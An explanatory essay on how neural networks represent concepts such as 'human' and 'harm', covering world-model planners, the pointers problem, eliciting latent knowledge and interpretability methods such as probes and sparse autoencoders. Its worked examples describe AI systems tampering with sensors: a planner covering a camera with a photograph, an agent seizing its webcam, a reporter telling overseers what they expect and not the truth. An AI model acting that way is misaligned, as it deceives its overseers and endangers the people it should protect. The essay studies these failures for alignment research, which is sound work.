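# How learned models represent concepts such as "human" and "harm", and how a planner can use them

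## World models, concepts and planners: the parts of the problem

Artificial neural networks learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers. No programmer writes in a definition of "human" or "harm". If a network responds differently to a person and to a pallet, training has produced some internal pattern that differs between the two. Researchers who study concept representation try to find out what these patterns are, where in the network they lie and how the rest of the system uses them. They draw mainly on interpretability research, which examines the internals of trained networks, and on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act by maximising a numerical reward. Both fields are relevant to the AI safety problem of making a system that chooses among plans give weight to whether a plan would hurt somebody.

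### A forklift and a worker

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. It receives camera images and a list of orders, and it sends commands to driverless forklifts. The operator has told it not to harm humans. The shortest route for one order to the loading bay runs down aisle 7 and takes 40 seconds; a detour takes 70. A worker walked into aisle 7 a minute ago, and no camera has shown her coming out. She may be standing behind a stack of pallets, or she may have left by the far end, which no camera covers.

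For that instruction to change the route, the agent has to represent the worker even though she is out of sight. It also has to predict what a moving forklift does to a person in its path and recognize the result as harm. Recognizing the harm then has to change which of the two routes the agent prefers.

An example with invented numbers shows how each part affects the choice of route. Suppose a route's score is minus its duration in seconds, minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the probability of injuring someone, and the agent estimates that probability as 1 in 100 for aisle 7 and zero for the detour. Aisle 7 scores $-40 - 0.01\lambda$ and the detour scores $-70$, so the agent takes the detour only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3,000. With a penalty of 1,000, the forklift takes aisle 7. It also takes aisle 7 with a penalty of ten million if the agent's model has nothing that represents an unseen person,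 because the estimated probability of injury is then zero.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the same point with a simpler agent. A system that aims to maximise the number of paperclips needs a world model that includes paperclips, because its goal refers to them. The essay also asks whether the concept of a human being exists anywhere in an AI's ontology, the set of kinds of things its model uses to describe the world. Alignment researchers use the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of making a goal refer to the right thing inside a learned model.

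### The planning loop

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including things the system cannot observe directly, though usage varies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world, in which they try out actions before taking them.

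Reinforcement learning makes the idea precise. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, here the actual positions of every person, pallet and forklift. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, here the camera frames, and takes an action $a_t$. Its history $h_t$ is everything it has observed and done so far. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to states and actions, such as a small penalty for each second of delay. A planner is the component that compares courses of action by their predicted results and picks one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a planner can use a learned model.

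The loop begins with an encoder, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, which compresses the history into a list of numbers. The encoder is usually a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. The compressed state $z_t$ can include latent variables, which are quantities the model infers but never observes, such as whether the worker is still in aisle 7. An encoder that read only the current frame could not track her while she was behind the pallets.

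Next the model predicts. For each candidate sequence of actions it rolls the state forward, drawing $z_{k+1}$ from a learned distribution $p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_k, a_k)$, until it reaches a horizon of $H$ steps. Then comes the score, for which a common form is

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(z_k, a_k) + V(z_{t+H})\right],$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward of each step and the expectation averages over the futures that the model treats as possible. $V$ is a value function. In general a value function is whatever part of a system scores predicted states or plans so that the planner can prefer one to another; in reinforcement learning it usually estimates the total reward still to come from a state. It lets the planner look past its horizon. A forklift two metres short of the worker at full speed has incurred no penalty yet, and a good value function already gives that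 state a low score.

Finally, the planner picks the sequence with the best score, executes only its first action, takes in a new observation and starts again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and Zhu notes that constant replanning limits the damage from prediction errors.

An outcome can affect the agent's choice of plan only through the scoring step. In the planner of *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), the goal is an image, which the encoder turns into a target $z_g$. The cost of a plan is the squared distance between $z_g$ and the predicted final state, and a search procedure ranks the candidates by that distance alone. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also scores a plan by a cost on its predicted final state. If the goal given to such a planner is an image of the order standing in the loading bay, an injury on the way there counts only to the extent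 that it changes the final state, even if the world model forecasts the collision perfectly. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) notes that learning to predict a state does not yet establish how much future reward it yields.

A planner can also get its scores right when its world model predicts states badly. *VPFlow* (2026) compares an agent whose model learned to predict future latent states with one whose model learned to predict only their value. Over 16-step rollouts, the second model's predicted states were further from the real ones but closer to them in value, and the agent still reached its goals. A model that ignores irrelevant detail learns faster, but the reward determines what is relevant, which can put workers at risk. Zhu calls a latent state control-sufficient if an agent that sees only that state can earn as much reward as one that sees the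 full history. If a forklift's reward depends only on time, a latent state that doesn't distinguish "person in the aisle" from "pallet in the aisle" can be control-sufficient, provided both delay the forklift equally. The training data may do little to correct this, because, as the Shanghai team point out, safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set.

### Separate modules and single networks

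In model-based reinforcement learning, an engineer can identify the separate parts of the system. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV2, a video game agent with a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. The actor and critic learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates. The world model stays fixed while they learn, so the value estimates do not change its representations. The critic can therefore assign different values to two situations only if the world model already represents them differently.

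MuZero, a game-playing program from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns its own model of the game, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero searched through moves using the true rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the learned model into three functions: one maps observations to a hidden state, one predicts the next hidden state and reward after an action, and one predicts a value and a policy (a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does). All three are trained jointly to get rewards, values and policies right. The hidden state has, in the 2019 paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". We therefore know which function computes value, but have no guarantee that its input represents anything like a worker.

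A language model has no such addresses. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token becomes a vector that passes through the layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a small subnetwork called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information in the vector, and both add their results to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually look for concepts there because each layer reads from it and writes to it.

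Such a network can do the work of several modules. Zhu considers an agent's history written as a sequence of tokens: a goal, then alternating observations and actions. The network serves as a policy when it predicts the next action and as a world model when it predicts the next observation, and it learns both from one training objective. Zhu adds that predicting plausible sequences does not ensure accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

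*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which performs well enough on a diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that extracts an approximation of that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, as in the warehouse, and to agents that act partly at random, for which the extracted model is less accurate. The original algorithm examines only which actions the agent takes towards different goals, so it doesn't show where in the activations the information is stored, or whether any one variable there corresponds to a worker.

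The theorems do not supply a planner either, so researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews two cases from games. Jenner and colleagues detected upcoming best moves inside the chess network Leela Chess Zero, and Bush and colleagues found vectors in an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that encode the moves needed to solve it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for language models. Under its definition, a network plans only if it holds a representation of a later word that both causes the network to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model activates internal features for "accountant", which lead it to write "an" instead of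 "a". Even the larger models seldom planned in rhyming couplets, where they would have to plan across a whole line.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that a simple readout trained on activations at the line break could often recover the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested. The study then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line even though the line break also carried information about the rhyme. Both studies cover fairly small open models and report signals that grow with model size, so they don't establish a limit for larger systems. A language-model agent can also plan openly, by writing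 out its options.

The experiment closest to the warehouse comes from Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, steer through grid mazes, and trained a readout to reconstruct the maze from its activations. The reconstruction was coarse, with around 70% of cells correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the true map were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests the model was acting on an inaccurate internal map. But replacing activations in single layers didn't change the model's moves, so it remains unproven that this map causes them.

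A language model may contain something like a value function. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that fewer than 1% of the coordinates of a model's activations suffice to predict whether it will answer a problem correctly. Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random coordinates did no damage. They call this causal evidence preliminary. If it holds up, they have found an expectation of success at the task, which in the aisle 7 example would track whether the order arrives.

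### Six conditions

For people to rely on the instruction not to harm humans, the following have to be true of the agent.

1. The concepts exist in the model. Some pattern in the activations varies with whether a human is present, and some pattern with whether anyone comes to harm, even when no camera shows it.
2. Researchers can locate them, for instance as directions in the space of activations, and can tell them apart from neighbours such as "high-visibility vest".
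3. The model relates them to each other and to the rest of the scene, so that a forklift hitting a worker differs from a worker hitting a forklift.
4. They feed the value function. The score of the aisle 7 plan falls as predicted harm rises, and it falls far enough to change the choice.
5. They survive optimisation. When the planner searches through thousands of plans, the winner avoids actual harm as well as the pattern that usually signals it.
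6. People can check all of this before a forklift moves.

Each of these parts can fail while the others work. A system may represent the worker in fine detail but score plans only by delivery time. Or it may lower the score for predicted harm and still favour a strange plan because the readout misses the harm that plan would cause.

Putting a sentence in the prompt does not by itself establish any of the six. If a planner ranks plans by a fixed numerical cost, a rule that isn't part of the cost has no effect. In a language model, the sentence does change the activations at all later tokens, and often the behaviour too. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door across the maze and explained in the prompt what keys and doors do, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of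 runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They conjecture that an association between keys and progress in games, learned in training, was competing with the goal in the prompt.

For a similar reason, obedience in ordinary cases is weak evidence that an agent is using the concept "human". A warehouse agent that routes its forklifts around every visible worker may be responding only to orange vests, or to the delivery delays that people in an aisle cause. Neither response would protect a worker behind the pallets in aisle 7, because no camera shows her vest and she delays nothing until the forklift reaches her.

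## Why a goal must refer to a variable inside the model

The warehouse operator cares whether the worker in aisle 7 gets hurt, and a camera image is only evidence about that. In the agent's world model, the worker's condition is a latent variable. A designer can score plans by a predicted observation, which is easy to specify, or by the latent variable, which someone first has to find in the model.

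### Two planners with the same world model

Suppose the operator installs a camera that looks down aisle 7, and it shows the worker standing there. Let $U$ be the statement that she is unhurt after the delivery, and $C$ the statement that the camera then shows an unhurt worker. One planner's goal is to make $C$ true, and the other's is to make $U$ true. Each loses one point per second, plus 10,000 points times the probability that its goal statement is false.

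Both use the same world model, with invented numbers. As before, the risk of injury is 1 in 100 in aisle 7 and zero on the detour. If she is unhurt, there is a 5% chance that she has stepped out of the picture by the end. A third plan takes 45 seconds: a forklift first hangs a photograph of the healthy worker in front of the lens, then drives down the aisle. The model predicts the camera image by way of her condition:

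$$P(C) = P(C \mid U)\,P(U) + P(C \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U).$$

With the lens clear, this comes to $0.95 \times P(U)$. With the photograph in place it is 1, whatever happens to her.

| Plan | Seconds | $P(U)$ | $P(C)$ | Score when aiming at $C$ | Score when aiming at $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 70 | 1 | 0.95 | −570 | −70 |
| Aisle 7 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.9405 | −635 | −140 |
| Cover the lens, then aisle 7 | 45 | 0.99 | 1 | −45 | −145 |

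The planner that aims at $C$ covers the lens, while the planner that aims at $U$ takes the detour. If covering the lens were impossible, both would take the detour, and an operator watching them could not tell them apart. Increasing the penalty strengthens the first planner's preference for covering the lens. With a penalty of one million points, the detour scores −50,070 for that planner, while covering the lens still scores −45.

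### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values work like the second planner's score. He models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The agent's world model is a causal graph, a network of variables $X$ with arrows from causes to effects, and it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. It picks the action $a$ that maximises

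$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(A = a)\right],$$

where $do$ means that the agent sets the action itself. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent: trees, cars, other people's feelings. The agent works out only the parts of the graph that a decision requires, so its utility can depend on the happiness of a stranger it will never think about.

The agent uses the expectation as an estimate, but it cares about $u(X)$ itself, and $X$ is a variable in the agent's own model. For a machine with a different model to help, someone has to specify which functions of which variables, in the machine's model or in the world, correspond to $X$. This is called the pointers problem. Some variables have no counterpart, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person may value. Others probably have one. For example, the concept "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs across the Earth and helps with prediction,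 so a very different model could contain it too. Research on natural latents develops this idea.

Wentworth derives several familiar failures from this setup. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from how she ranks them. One world contains a genocide that the pictures barely show, so she ranks it equal to a peaceful one. If she gives low ranks only to worlds with news photographs of mass graves, the AI can learn to prefer killings that stay out of the news. It then maximises her estimate of $u$, much as the first planner maximised what the camera showed.

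The AI could instead describe its possible actions to a person and ask her to rank them. She would then need an accurate model of her own to work out their consequences, and that model would need variables for describing the actions. A premodern thinker, for example, had no variables for describing genetic engineering.

We can infer even less about her utility function $u$ from her behaviour. Suppose $u = u_1(X_1) + u_2(X_2)$, where $X_1$ is the welfare of the worker in aisle 7 and $X_2$ is the welfare of a person abroad whom her choices don't affect. The second term has the same expected value under every action, so it cancels when she compares actions. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with any $u_2$, including one that is higher when that person suffers.

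A machine that copies the human's world model also copies its errors. If the machine uses a better model instead, that model may not contain the variables that $u$ takes as inputs.

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) distinguishes ontology mismatch, which he takes to be Wentworth's main subject, from several problems that he thinks are easy to confuse with it. In an ontology mismatch, a machine has an exact description of someone's values, but its own model lacks the things those values refer to. One of the other problems is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to define what their evaluation would be if they could. Another is that designers can't write out human values in full and need a compact instruction that makes a system learn them. A third is that the data may not identify the values. Stuart Armstrong has argued that even a preference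 for simple explanations can select a utility function with its sign reversed. A machine that overcame all of these problems could still have an incentive to manipulate people into values that are easier to satisfy.

His example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model each symptom and link but have no variable for depression, while the people it is helping want depression gone but cannot follow that much detail. The AI should not try to convince them that the depression is cured, and if it adopts their cruder model, it will give them poor treatment.

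Wentworth's remedy is to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the system should then recognise the failure rather than act on the best of the bad ones. He would have the AI use models that people believe track what they care about. A patient can trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of her depression above her own without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, people need a reason to expect the AI's estimate to correlate with the truth. Rewarding the AI for agreeing with people's own estimates would reward it for fooling people.

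One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that losing a variable matters much. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still wants to protect her family, because few of her values depended on the variable "ghost". This argument is plausible for ghosts but weaker for "person" or "injury", because nearly every rule in a warehouse depends on those variables.

### Finding diamonds in a learned model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets aside the complexity of human values by imagining an agent with unlimited computing power and a precisely defined goal. The agent must make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers still face two unknowns. Physicists may not have found what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even with complete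 physics, the programmers may not know how the agent's model represents a carbon atom.

AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent whose programmers don't know how it represents the world. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs, up to a certain length and running time, that predict its next sensory inputs. If it has a webcam, programmers can interpret a successful program's output, because that output has to match the webcam's data. But they have no general method for finding the number of diamonds represented inside the program, even if it simulates the world atom by atom. If they instead reward the agent when its webcam shows diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of them.

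The agent's designers could instead fix the representation in advance. Suppose every hypothesis has to describe a universe of classical atoms, with carbon as object type 6, and the utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Our universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of these hypotheses describes it directly. Once the agent has seen the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis left is a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer universe, with unpredictable effects on ours.

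A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. A realistic agent would need it well before discovering any new physics, because it models an aircraft by its wings for one purpose and by its atoms for another, and it keeps finding more efficient descriptions as it learns. A warehouse agent might begin with one category for people and later split it by posture and movement, which would leave a value function that refers to the old category without an input.

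Rebinding can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal does not determine whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Defining "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions and abilities already answers that question.

One suggested remedy is to limit the agent to hypotheses written in a readable language, such as causal graphs. A program could then search the model for whatever fits a structural description of diamond, or for the common cause of a set of labelled diamond pictures. It would repeat the search after every change to the model and consult the programmers when several candidates matched.

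A critic in the comments on Arbital's entry calls the problem an artefact of the example, which leads people to bind a word by hand to part of a fixed ontology. He thinks an agent that learned the meaning of "programmer" from its perceptions would keep adjusting that meaning as its model of physics improved. He still sees a real problem in getting agents to care about the outside world. Language models learn words from their use, so they are closer to the agent he describes than AIXI-tl is. But a system that learns the word "diamond" from examples could form a concept of diamonds or of whatever makes people say "diamond", and the examples may not distinguish the two.

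### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a precise procedure for rebinding in very small models. In the paper, an agent has a utility function $U$ defined on the states of an old model $O_0$, and now has a better model $O_1$. It cannot evaluate anything in $O_1$ until it translates $U$, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An agent that values only its own sensory inputs avoids the crisis because those inputs do not change, but de Blanc rejects this solution because the agent's builders care about the outside world.

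He looks for a function $\phi$ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The translated utility of a new state is then the expected value of $U$ under that distribution. A companion function $\phi^{-1}$ goes the other way and need not be an exact inverse. Each model has a transition matrix $T^x$ for every action $x$ and a matrix $A$ that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Good translations make each model able to simulate the other. In the version that his text describes (the printed formula has an extra factor in the observation terms), they minimise

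$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns, each of which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first term, for example, compares the new model's prediction of an action's effect on a new state with the prediction obtained by translating that state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating the result back.

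In his test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as it should be. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square, the same mapping would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503, and the method provides no way to tell whether the middle square should count for about half.

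de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. For the worker there is a further difficulty. The mapping depends only on what the agent observes in each state and how each state responds to actions. If an injured worker and a resting one looked the same to the agent and responded the same way to everything it could do, the method could exchange them without any cost.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

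With a neural network, designers can instead train a readout to answer questions about the hidden state. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine what such a readout would learn. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses the camera's past images and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video that would follow, and a search picks actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train a readout, which they call a reporter, that gives people this information when they ask whether the diamond is still there.

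Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ the video and $a$ the actions. People label the training examples based on the video and the actions, so each label is $y = h(v, a)$, where $h$ is human judgement. One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes an answer $T(z)$ by converting the predictor's variables into human ones. Another, the human simulator, computes $h(v, a)$, which is what a person would conclude from the same video and actions.

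The designers cannot label cases that people misjudge, so they use only cases that people judge correctly. In all of these, $T(z) = h(v, a) = y$, so both reporters have the same training error. The labels therefore do not steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network to reduce that error, toward either reporter. If a few labels are wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and has the lower error. When tampering fools people, as a good enough photograph over the lens in aisle 7 would, the direct translator reports the injury but the human simulator reports an unhurt worker. A planner that relied on the human simulator would again have a reason to cover the lens.

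Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails. Some remedies improve the labels. A person could plan the tampering herself and label the result, since she knows what an observer would miss. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would also match her labels, and would later fail on tampering that exploits physics people don't know. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but explaining what a predictor has learned may take far more computation than training it. An automated search could find the most predictive world model that people could adopt. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", so people can no longer say which labels are right.

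Other remedies add a penalty meant to favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity can do this because the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, whereas the human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. This penalty stops working when the predictor is so large that the dictionary is longer than the model of human reasoning. Designers could also penalise a reporter that answers only after the predictor has finished computing the video, because the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The time penalty can fail if a robber first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it, so the quickest reporter gives the wrong answer.

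A more promising idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many similar situations. If it reports tampering only where a person could have noticed it, the pattern may reveal that it isn't answering truthfully. A reporter might learn to produce consistent falsehoods, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that its argument for this is far from conclusive. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

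Many researchers expect the problem to be easier in practice. The predictor already represents what is happening, so training on easy questions may well produce a direct translator, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. Their counterexamples show that this training could fail but don't estimate how often it would. Experiments on latent knowledge can measure that for particular networks. Adding cameras may also help in practice, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would keep working against a system searching for ever more sophisticated plans.

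### Modelling what evaluators believe

A designer who knew what people believed when they gave feedback could correct for their mistaken beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A designer who knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball can count their approval in favour of grasping.

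Lang and Forré assume that people value features according to a vector of weights $w$. A piece of behaviour has true feature strengths $\lambda$, so its true value is $\lambda \cdot w$. The evaluator believes the strengths are $\varepsilon$ and gives the score $\varepsilon \cdot w$. If the designer knows $\varepsilon$ and the score for enough examples that the beliefs span all the features, the designer can solve for a unique $w$ and then apply it to the true strengths $\lambda$.

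One example concerns computer code with four features: a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. A block with true strengths $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ is valid but vulnerable. The evaluator misses the vulnerability, so she believes the strengths are $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, her scores are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one block in which she notices a vulnerability is enough to determine the weight.

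Suppose her true weights are $(-10, -2, 1, 3)$, with −10 on vulnerabilities. Two blocks have the same true features, but she misreads one and scores it 3, and reads the other correctly and scores it −7. A designer who models her beliefs subtracts the first score from the second and recovers −10. A designer who ignores her beliefs sees two different scores for the same features. If her scores on the other blocks fix the remaining weights, a least-squares fit averages these two scores to −2 and sets the weight on vulnerabilities to −5, half its true value.

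Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, or a record of people's beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore suggest using a large pretrained model's activations in place of the true features. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. It would be a human simulator, as in the vault failure, but one built on purpose. They propose making it by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or taking a less capable version from earlier in training. The designer would fit a linear readout that predicts people's scores from the second version's activations, then attach that readout to the first version.

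They describe this method as preliminary and have not tested it. A model can write like a mistaken evaluator while its activations still represent the truth, in which case the correction fails. The method also requires a linear map from the activations to the concepts people use, and evaluators must recognise each kind of harm in at least some examples. If no evaluator recognised a crushed foot in a video from aisle 7, their feedback could not determine how much a crushed foot should count.

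## How networks encode concepts and how researchers locate them

Many interpretability researchers expect networks to allow the kind of linear readout that Lang and Forré's method needs, and call this expectation the linear representation hypothesis. Most methods for finding a concept such as "person" inside a network rely on it.

### Concepts as directions

In the simplest form of the hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present in the input. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write this as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the vector for concept $i$. Most methods also give each concept a strength $\alpha_i$ and allow for an error $\varepsilon$:

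$$h = \alpha_1 c_1 + \alpha_2 c_2 + \dots + \alpha_n c_n + \varepsilon.$$

The direction of $c_i$ identifies the concept, and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly it is present. An image of a worker beside a forklift would produce roughly the "person" vector plus the "forklift" vector, plus vectors for everything else in view. A plain sum has no order, so it is the same whether a forklift hits a worker or a worker hits a forklift. Zhang and McCoy propose fixing this with tensor products, which combine each concept's vector with a vector for its role.

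A layer that computes $d$ numbers can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, $d$ is 3,584, but the model has learned about far more than 3,584 things. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. Spaces with many dimensions contain enormous numbers of such directions, because the cosine between two random ones is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.017 for Gemma-2-9B.

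Superposition causes interference, because a readout for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept. With $k$ other concepts active at strength 1 and random overlaps, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For Gemma-2-9B this is 0.12 when 50 concepts are active and 0.53 when 1,000 are, compared with a signal of 1 from the concept itself. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. In a real network the overlaps aren't random, and related concepts can overlap much more.

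### Difference of means

Suppose each activation vector in a very small network has three numbers. The network's vector for "person" is $p = (1, 0, 0)$, for "forklift" $f = (0, 1, 0)$ and for "high-visibility vest" $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Each has length 1, and the vest vector overlaps with the person vector, since $p \cdot v = 0.6$.

To find the person direction by difference of means, a researcher collects activations from inputs with a person ($H^+$) and without one ($H^-$), averages each group and subtracts:

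$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

Say the first group contains a person alone, $(1, 0, 0)$, and a person beside a forklift, $(1, 1, 0)$. The second contains an empty aisle, $(0, 0, 0)$, and a forklift alone, $(0, 1, 0)$. The averages are $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0)$, so $w = (1, 0, 0)$, which is $p$. The forklift cancels out because it is equally common in both groups.

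The score of a new activation $h$ is its projection $h \cdot w$. Both images with a person score 1 and both without one score 0, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. An image of a vest hanging on a hook gives the activation $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and a score of 0.6, so the readout wrongly detects a person.

Correlated concepts cause a worse error. If every person in the sample wears a vest and no vest appears without a person, the same calculation gives $w = p + v = (1.6, 0, 0.8)$. A vest on a hook and a person without a vest then both score 1.6, so no threshold can separate them. The method assumes that the concept is the only thing that differs systematically between the two groups.

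### Trained probes

A linear probe also scores an activation by projecting it onto a direction, but gradient descent chooses the direction. For labels $y_i$ of 1 (person) or 0 (no person), training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\Big], \qquad s_i = \sigma(h_i \cdot w + b),$$

where $b$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the training set includes vests without people, the probe can learn a direction such as $w = (1, 0, -0.75)$. This scores a person at 1 and a forklift at 0, and it also scores the vest at $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the false alarm disappears.

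Those three requirements fix all three numbers in $w$. If the network also has a vector for "pallet", say $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$, then pallets score 0.6, and changing $w$ to correct this would break one of the requirements. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear readout generally cannot score zero on every concept except its target. Training also corrects only for distractors that appear in the examples.

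A probe may predict a concept from information that the network never uses. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between a model's activations containing information and the model using it. A probe's success at predicting a concept across many contexts is evidence that the activations contain information about it. To claim that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and observe a systematic change in behaviour.

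### Sparse autoencoders

With difference of means and probes, the researcher has to choose a concept in advance and find examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. It is a second, separate network with two layers:

$$z = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain. Training minimises

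$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one counts. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In the two autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested most closely, $z$ has about 131,000 entries, of which only ten or eleven are typically active on a token.

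The features are numbered but have no names. Usually a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description, and the website Neuronpedia publishes many of these descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions. For each post they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as present if that share exceeded a cutoff. They then scored how well the feature matched each tag using F1, which is high only when the feature is present in most posts with the tag and few without it. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

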